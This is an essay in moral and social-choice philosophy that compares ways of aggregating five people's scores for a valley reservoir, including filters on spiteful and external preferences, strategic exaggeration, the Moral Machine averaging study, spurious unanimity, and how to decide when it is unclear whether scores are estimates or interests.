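All these rules take people's interests as given, but some interests may not deserve any weight. Suppose P1's 9 for the reservoir consists of 6 points for irrigation and 3 for the pleasure of seeing P4 flooded out. Suppose also that P5 would give the reservoir a 7 based on personal benefit alone, but lowers the score to 4 out of sympathy for P4.

Harsanyi would leave out P1's spite. In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, a collection edited by Sen and Williams, he argued that utilitarians count people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another. He therefore excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. P1 would remain a full member of the group, and P1's interest in irrigation would still count like anyone else's.

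Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) draws a different line, between personal preferences, about what one will enjoy oneself, and external preferences, about what other people should get. If people who never swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer's interest counts once through the swimmer and again through the admirers. How much a person counts then depends partly on how popular they are. This objection applies to external preferences based on sympathy as well as those based on spite.

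The choice of filter changes the result:

| What counts | A: reservoir | B: small weir | C: no building |
|---|---|---|---|
| All preferences | **31** | 30 | 25 |
| All except spite | 28 | **30** | 25 |
| Personal preferences only | **31** | 30 | 25 |

Removing only the spite makes the weir win. Removing P5's sympathy as well restores the reservoir's lead, because P4's loss no longer counts twice. Dworkin's objection seems right here. But if P5 were worried about people downstream who had no scores in the table, removing that concern would leave them out. In that case, the organiser should add them to the table.

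Robert Goodin's *Laundering Preferences* (1986) distinguishes filters on what goes into a decision from filters on what comes out. Leaving out P1's spite filters the inputs, and the reservoir could still win if enough people needed the water. A right not to lose one's home filters the outputs, so it would rule out the reservoir regardless of anyone's scores. Goodin also argues that people often launder their own preferences, because they have desires they would rather not act on.

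That suggests people could filter their own scores. P1 might feel some satisfaction at the thought of P4's flooded house and still agree that it shouldn't affect the plan. The form could ask people to leave out any wish to see others do badly. But a spiteful person may not comply, and an organiser who sees only a score of 9 can't tell how much of it is spite. It would help to agree on the filter before anyone sees the scores, so that nobody can choose one for its effect on the result.

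Some corrections rely on the person's own values. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, argues that we should count people's informed preferences instead of their actual ones. In his example, a man with pneumonia asks for the wrong medicine but really prefers the one that works. Harsanyi also discounts compulsions and pretended preferences, but in cases such as drug addiction he defers to the person's own careful judgment of what is best for them. If P4's house is above the waterline, the organiser can correct P4's score in the same way.

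Excluding spite is different, because P1 may be fully informed and still enjoy seeing P4 suffer. Saying that this enjoyment gives P1 no claim is a moral judgment. A realist can regard the judgment as true, and might average several people's opinions to estimate which interests are legitimate. An anti-realist can make the same judgment as part of her commitment to treating people well. The filter therefore brings back moral claims without requiring moral realism. But a group that uses it can't call the result neutral between everyone's values, since P1 might value revenge.

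Dworkin's filter requires fewer additional moral assumptions than Harsanyi's. Anyone who accepts that each person should count equally already has a reason not to count someone twice, whereas Harsanyi's filter requires a separate judgment about which motives are bad. Each such judgment an organiser makes leaves less to compromise about. An organiser who dismissed P4's attachment to the house as sentimental would mostly be applying their own view of what matters.

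Filtering also changes the third premise of Harsanyi's theorem. If all five people preferred a plan only because it would humiliate a visitor, a group that excluded malicious preferences might reject the plan despite their agreement. The premise then has to refer to legitimate interests instead of whatever people want.

### Exaggerated scores

Even people with legitimate interests can misreport them. Suppose P5 expects the reservoir to win and reports a 0 for it instead of a 4. The totals become 27, 30 and 25, so the weir wins. P5's true score for the weir is 6, so P5 gains 2 points by lying.

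The reservoir's supporters can respond by raising their scores for it to 10, which brings its total back to 31. P4 can then lower the reservoir's score from 1 to 0. If this continues, P1, P2 and P3 may end up giving the reservoir 10 and the other plans 0, while P4 and P5 do the opposite. The totals are then 30 for the reservoir and 20 for each of the other plans. P4 and P5 can't change the result, because together they can give a plan at most 20 points.

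By then the sum is a majority vote, and the scores no longer show how much anyone cares. The loss is clearer in the altered example from earlier, where P1, P2 and P3 each give the reservoir a 7. With honest scores, the weir wins by 30 to 26. If everyone exaggerates in this way, the reservoir wins, and the group's true total is four points lower.

Majority voting also has a claim to fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, for choices between two options, majority rule is the only method that accepts every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike, and responds positively when someone changes their vote. But people who average scores presumably want the strength of each interest to matter.

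People can also manipulate the other three rules. Rescaling prevents people from stretching their whole scale, but P5 can still make the weir win by scoring it 8 instead of 6. If everyone else is honest, P1 can make the reservoir win under the Nash product or maximin by scoring both other plans 0. If P4 then scores the reservoir 0, all three plans tie at zero.

P5's lie works because P5 can guess how the others will score. Collecting the scores privately makes guessing harder, though perhaps not much harder on a panel of neighbours. The organiser can also look for independent evidence about people's interests, such as whether a house is really below the waterline.

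### Minorities under averaging

Exaggeration can also affect minorities when a group averages the principles behind its choices instead of scores for particular plans. The Moral Machine, an online platform, showed people a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, used 18,254,285 of these comparisons from 1,303,778 people. The researchers described each outcome by a list of features x, such as the number of pedestrians who would die. They estimated a list of weights θ for each person and averaged these lists. A car using the average weights would choose the outcome with the highest θ · x, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

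Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied this method mathematically in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*. Their model has a majority and a minority. Everyone within a group has the same weights, and the two groups' weight vectors have the same length, so they differ only in direction. The outcomes are equally likely to differ in any direction. The researchers asked how often the minority gets its way when the two groups disagree.

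If everyone is honest, the minority's share of these disputes is the angle between the average and the majority's weights, divided by the angle between the two groups' weights. This formula gives the following results:

| Angle between the groups | Minority of 30% prevails in | Minority of 40% prevails in |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 28% | 39% |
| 90° | 26% | 37% |
| 120° | 21% | 34% |
| 150° | 13% | 26% |
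| 170° | 4% | 11% |

The minority always gets less than its share of the population, and the gap grows as the groups disagree more. Only the direction of the averaged weights affects the car's choices, and when the groups are almost directly opposed, the minority's weights mostly cancel part of the majority's instead of changing that direction.

A Harsanyian, who favours adding up interests, could defend this result. If we treat each person's θ · x as their utility, a minority of 30% wins a dispute when each of its members has more than 7/3 times as much at stake as each member of the majority, which is exactly when the minority's combined stake is larger. Feffer and colleagues show that averaging doesn't give groups influence in proportion to their size, but Harsanyians don't claim that it does.

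That defence depends on the groups reporting their weights honestly. In the model's strategic version, each group can report a weight vector pointing in any direction, but can't make it longer. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can tilt its own report the other way and bring the average back to the direction it wants. If the groups reach a stable situation, where neither could do better by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. A minority of 30% whose weights are at 90° to the majority's would then go from winning 26% of disputes under honest reporting to winning none. With a minority of that size, a stable situation exists only if the angle between the groups' weights is less than about 155°.

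Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group don't have to conspire if they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine didn't have this information, and they answered questions about particular accidents instead of choosing their own weights. The analysis identifies a weakness of the method, but it isn't evidence that the visitors lied.

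The researchers also consider two alternatives. In their model, taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The other is to pick one person at random and follow their preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and a minority of 30% gets its way 30% of the time on average. But critics say this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't picked, which is a serious drawback for a very important decision.

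In the valley, picking a person at random and following their first choice would give the reservoir a 60% chance and building nothing a 40% chance. The expected total is 28.6 points, compared with 30 for the weir. The weir could never be chosen this way, because nobody ranks it first.

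## Where the two aims give different instructions, and how to choose when in doubt

The same fifteen scores for the valley have now given three different winners:

| | A: reservoir | B: small weir | C: no building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | **6.20** | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Estimate, if P1, P2 and P3 shared a source | 4.65 | 6.00 | **6.47** |
| Compromise by Nash product, fallback of 0 | 2592 | **7776** | 1296 |

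The estimate differs from the plain mean because it gives P1, P2 and P3 a combined 35% of the total weight instead of 60%. The Nash product treats all five people alike, as the plain mean does, but it multiplies instead of adding, so P4's very low score for the reservoir counts heavily against it.

### Copied, unreliable and outdated scores

If P1, P2 and P3 all relied on one consultant's report, together they contributed little more than one opinion about the plans. But they still have three farms, and if the river ran dry and all three lost their wells, each loss would count separately. People who rely on the same source should therefore get less weight in an estimate, but not in a compromise.

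Unreliable people are a similar case. In Mulligan's example, three doctors choose between two treatments. Two are junior doctors who are right 70% of the time, and the third is a specialist who is right 85% of the time. If they err independently, the log(p/(1 − p)) weights from earlier are about 0.85 for each junior doctor and 1.73 for the specialist. Even together, the junior doctors can't outweigh the specialist, so the group should ignore them.

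Giving them an equal say would reduce accuracy only slightly here, since a simple majority of the three would be right 84.7% of the time. But Mulligan's point that they have no legitimate complaint doesn't depend on the size of the difference. Judges have no claim to influence a diagnosis, but a party to a compromise is entitled to their share even if they are bad at diagnosis. If P3 misread the plans, the organiser may ignore P3's judgment, but still has to find out what P3's interests are and count them in full.

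New evidence can also move judgments and interests in opposite directions. Suppose a survey shows that the reservoir would fill every year. Anyone who judged it a bad plan because they expected it to stay empty should now score it higher. P4 might be one of these people, but the reservoir would now serve P4's interests less well, because the house would certainly flood.

However, evidence about facts may not make people's judgments fully agree. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay about how good the long-term future might be, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill accept that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. But they also warn that people who mostly agree today might disagree more after further reflection. Two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot are still close together, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. If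 the panel still disagrees after seeing the survey, its members may have different interests or different basic values.

### When everyone agrees

Even if all five people prefer the same plan, we may still need to choose between estimation and compromise. The Pareto principle in economics is the rule that a group should follow its members' unanimous preferences, and Harsanyi's third premise is a version of it. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that the rule is too broad because people can agree for conflicting reasons.

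In Mongin's main example, a poor country is considering a bridge to a richer, more modern neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and new techniques that the old way of life will disappear, and they would welcome that. The others expect only a little extra traffic, which would make life easier without threatening the traditions they value. Everyone wants the bridge, but they can't all be right about what it will do. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and thinks it gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge.

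*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen about to fight a duel to the death, where either can back out. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5. A man who thinks he will win with probability p prefers to fight if p − 5(1 − p) is positive, which requires p to be above 5/6, or about 83%. If each is 85% sure that he will win, both prefer to fight.

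Their beliefs can't both be correct, since their chances of winning must add up to 100%. If we average the two beliefs, each man has a 50% chance of winning and an expected value of −2, so both would be better off not fighting. Their values total −4 whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, but they don't conclude that society should forbid it.

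They propose a narrower principle, that a group should be indifferent between two prospects when all its members are indifferent and agree on the probabilities involved. They prove that a group that follows expected utility theory satisfies this principle exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with the probability weights adding up to 1. Under the unrestricted Pareto principle, a group whose members differ in both beliefs and tastes generally has to adopt one member's beliefs or tastes, or can't form consistent preferences.

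The theorem allows the two sets of weights to differ, so we can weight people's beliefs by their reliability and their utilities by their standing. A hydrologist can then have more influence over the rainfall forecast without having more influence over whose losses matter. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be, and without further conditions it even allows negative ones.

Agreement that comes from different tastes is less suspicious. If I prefer your pear and you prefer my apple, we can swap without either of us being mistaken. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) keep this kind of agreement by adding a test to unanimity. There must be some set of beliefs that, if everyone shared it, would give each person a reason for the preference. The duel fails the test because the first man would want to fight only if his chance of winning were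 above 5/6, while his opponent would want to fight only if that chance were below 1/6.

Mongin thinks that unanimity can be spurious even when everyone agrees about the facts. In another version of his example, everybody knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. Cynics want the old way of life to end, but they dislike making poor people's lives easier because they expect people who become better off to demand more political power. Sentimentalists want poor people to have easier lives and dislike losing the old way of life. Each group cares more about the result it wants, so both support the bridge. Mongin argues that an observer would have to decide which results are really good, and that the agreement can't settle this.

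This argument is convincing if the two groups are making judgments, because they contradict each other about both results, but less so if they are seeking a compromise. Suppose each group values the result it wants at 2 and the other result at −1. Each gains 1 point from the bridge, and no new information about its effects would make either group regret the decision. Averaging their values for each result separately also gives a total of 1, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But in the duel, averaging beliefs and tastes separately can reverse a preference that everyone shares, because an expected value multiplies the two.

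Even unanimous beliefs can be misleading. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew a black ball would say 90%, and someone who drew a white ball would say 10%. If both say 10%, the average is also 10%. But an observer who understands the setup can infer that both balls were white, so the probability of an even number is 100%.

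If the two people heard each other's answers, they would also realise this and change their minds. The organiser should therefore let people share their evidence before averaging their beliefs. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection to the narrower principle of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, which can still require a group to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would give up if they pooled their private information.

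In the valley, the organiser should therefore ask why all five people gave the weir a 6. If they expect the same effects and are content with them, their agreement is a good reason to accept the weir in a compromise. If P1 expects the weir to irrigate the fields and P4 expects it to wash away in the first storm, the identical scores are a much weaker reason to accept it.

### What the losing side should think

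Suppose the panel votes 3 to 2 for the reservoir over not building, with P4 and P5 in the minority. MacLean (2011), in *Desire, Decision and Faculty*, quotes Rousseau's advice to an outvoted citizen that the result "proves nothing else but that I was mistaken" about the general will.

If the votes are judgments, the result is evidence that the minority was mistaken, but "proves" is too strong for a panel of five. Suppose each person is independently right 60% of the time. A margin of one vote makes the majority 1.5 times as likely to be right as wrong, so P4 should put the chance of having been mistaken at 60%. If an assembly of 101 such people divided 60 to 41, the odds in favour of the majority would be more than 2,000 to 1. But if P1, P2 and P3 all followed one report that is right 60% of the time, their three votes provide only as much evidence as one. P4 and P5 should then think the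 majority has a 40% chance of being right.

Rousseau thought that people don't always see the good they want, and on MacLean's reading they can even be wrong about what it consists of. MacLean's example is North America in the 1950s, when most people wanted their children to be healthy but didn't know the dangers of chemicals such as DDT, and the few who warned about them might be dismissed as cranks. Those few had reason to recheck their evidence, but they would have been wrong to conclude that they were mistaken just because they were outnumbered.

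If the votes are reports of interests, P4 learns how the plans affect the others but gets no reason to think that losing a house to the reservoir is any less bad for P4. The majority may owe P4 compensation, such as the cost of a new house or a better chance of prevailing in the next decision. The specialist in Mulligan's example owes the junior doctors no such compensation. They can complain if the group ignored useful evidence, but they would be complaining on behalf of the patient.

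When people vote with mixed motives, we can't give everyone on the losing side the same message. Telling P4 "you were mistaken" would be false if P4 had correctly reported an interest, and it might lead the majority to overlook what it owes P4. But if P4 had misjudged the rainfall, compensating P4 for losing the vote would treat P4's mistake as a harm done to P4.

### Estimating first and compromising second

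People often want different things and are also unsure what each plan would do. In that case, the organiser can first estimate how each plan would affect each person and then compromise between their interests.

Suppose the valley scores represent interests, and that P4's score of 1 for the reservoir assumes the house will flood but would be 7 if it stayed dry. P1, P2 and P3, who all relied on the consultant's report, put the chance of a flood at 20%. P4 puts it at 90% and P5 at 70%. With the weights we used for the common source, the combined estimate is 59%, so P4's expected score is about 3.5. If the other scores stay the same, the reservoir's Nash product rises from 2592 to about 9000, above the weir's 7776. The weir would win only if the chance of a flood were above two thirds.

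P1, P2 and P3 have reduced weight in the first stage, where they are judging a fact, but full weight in the second. Similarly, the panel may overrule P4 about the waterline but not about how much losing the house would matter to P4.

P4 might object that nobody will experience a score of 3.5, because the house will either flood or stay dry. The objection is serious if the group cares about how people actually end up as well as their prospects. The organiser could respond by adding a promise to pay for a new house if the flood happens.

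We could also mistake interests for errors in the first stage. The earlier formula for estimating someone's informed preferences moves their score towards the group's mean, and could turn P4's 1 into a 3.6. That is almost the same number as before, but it would come from the scores of people whose houses are elsewhere, not from evidence about P4's house. Other people's reports should change the estimate of P4's interest only if they contain information about P4 or something that affects P4.

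The method can also leave out things that matter. The organiser can include people who live downstream in the second stage by adding their interests to the table, but Forethought points out that some things, such as nature or beauty, might be valuable without being good for anyone. If P5 scores the reservoir low because they think an untouched river is valuable in itself, that judgment has no obvious place in a table of personal interests.

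The organiser also needs a rule for the second stage, such as the sum or the Nash product. A moral realist may think one of these rules is correct and ask the panel to estimate which. An anti-realist has to defend the choice of rule some other way. The two-stage method therefore handles uncertainty about rainfall and houses, but doesn't remove uncertainty about morality.

### How far to rely on moral realism

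Philosophers disagree about moral realism. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 philosophical questions in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to Carini's *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% anti-realism. Among atheists, 59% favoured realism, so religious belief doesn't explain most of the support for it.

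The survey is a good reason not to be certain whether realism is true, but it can't support a precise probability such as 62%. Philosophers read many of the same books and learn from one another, so their opinions are far from independent. They may also mean different things by "realism". Forethought notes that academic philosophers often count subjectivism as a form of realism, although subjectivists think that moral truths depend on people's attitudes. Some of the philosophers who chose realism might therefore reject it in the stronger sense used here.

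Even if we knew precisely how probable moral realism is, we still wouldn't know how much weight to give to estimation, because realists can add up interests and anti-realists can estimate what people would want if they were better informed. In practice, whether people are reporting judgments or interests usually matters more, and the organiser can learn a lot about that by asking them. Doubt about realism matters most for the moral disagreements that remain once people agree about the facts and have reported their interests separately.

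### Comparing the two mistakes

An organiser who is unsure which aim is right might mistake people's interests for estimates of one true value, and so give less weight to people whose interests are unusual or resemble one another's. The organiser might also mistake estimates for interests, and so give wrong opinions a share of influence that only interests deserve.

The first mistake harms particular people, most likely those with unusual interests, because their scores look like errors. Collecting more scores doesn't help if the method keeps discounting the same people. The second mistake can harm everyone the decision affects, including people who had no part in it, such as the doctors' patient. It is also easy to make when a question of fact looks like a matter of preference. Mulligan's example is a new country deciding which side of the road to drive on. He cites a 1969 study as evidence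 that driving on the left causes fewer accidents. If that is right, a compromise based on what people are used to could cause deaths.

Neither mistake is always worse, so we need to compare their costs in each case. In the valley, we can do this by calculating how far each plan falls short of the best one under each aim. We first put the Nash products on the same scale as the scores by taking their fifth roots, which gives 4.82 for the reservoir, 6.00 for the weir and 4.19 for no building. The shortfalls are then:

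| | A: reservoir | B: small weir | C: no building |
|---|---|---|---|
| If estimation is right | 1.82 | 0.47 | 0 |
| If the Nash compromise is right | 1.18 | 0 | 1.81 |

Let q be the probability that estimation is the right aim for these scores. The expected shortfall is 0.47q for the weir and 1.81(1 − q) for building nothing, so the weir is better unless q is above about 79%. The reservoir is worse than the weir under both aims.

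If the organiser instead thinks that a fair compromise should maximise the sum of interests, the shortfalls under compromise are 0 for the reservoir, 0.2 for the weir and 1.2 for building nothing. The weir then has the lowest expected shortfall if q is between about 13% and 68%. So under either compromise rule, the weir is a reasonable choice for an organiser with substantial doubts about which aim is right.

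The calculation assumes that losing a point of estimated value is as bad as losing a point by the standard of compromise, which the scores don't establish. Someone who thinks it especially wrong to treat P4 unfairly could double the second row, and the weir would then be the better choice unless q was above about 89%. The same difficulty arises when people compare moral theories. The organiser should check whether the decision changes under other reasonable scales.

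### When there is no good middle option

The weir suits both aims because it scores only 0.47 points below the top option on the best estimate and has the highest Nash product. Some decisions may not have an option like this. If the valley's geology ruled out a weir, not building would score higher than the reservoir on the best estimate, by 6.47 to 4.65, but the reservoir would have the higher Nash product, by 2592 to 1296. The organiser would then have to choose between the two aims or find another plan.

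A plan between two others may also be worse than both. Suppose the alternative to the weir is a half-sized reservoir that would still flood P4's house but hold too little water for the farms, and everyone scores it 4. It would then come last in both the estimate and the compromise.

Forethought describes the same problem for moral views. Two groups can sometimes share resources so that both get nearly everything they want. For example, people who care only about happiness and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society that is both happy and wise. But two groups that agree that worship is important but disagree about which god to worship may have no such option, even though their views seem much more alike. The essay also points out that a majority could vote to ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly, which would remove a good compromise before anyone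 could propose it.

When no option does well under both aims, the organiser can still compare expected shortfalls. Without the weir, choosing the reservoir falls 1.82 points short if estimation is right, while leaving the valley alone falls only about 0.62 points short if the Nash compromise is right. Leaving the valley alone is therefore the better choice unless q is below about 25%. Looking for ways to change the options, such as moving the waterline or compensating P4, would also help.

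In a Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill apply similar reasoning about stakes to a much larger question, which is whether to act as if people's moral views would eventually converge. Suppose they wouldn't, and that you have a billionth of the world's power. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that even if you increased your power a hundredfold, you would add only about a millionth of the value you could achieve with all of the world's power. Now suppose that views would converge, and that if humanity survives, the future would achieve 10% of its potential value on average. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.001% would add the same amount, since 0.00001 × 0.1 is a millionth. They think a person could do better than this, so they recommend acting mostly as if views would converge.

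The argument depends on comparing what is at stake in the two cases, which is hard to do neutrally. MacAskill says he would probably care more about the very large-scale future if views converged, and the essay calls this a much more debatable reason for focusing on that case. Someone with different values might care just as much if views didn't converge. The panel could use the argument more modestly, to consider what it would gain by waiting. If further discussion might bring its members' moral judgments together, they have a reason to prefer a plan they can reverse later, such as delaying the reservoir, because building it next year would be easier than restoring a flooded valley.
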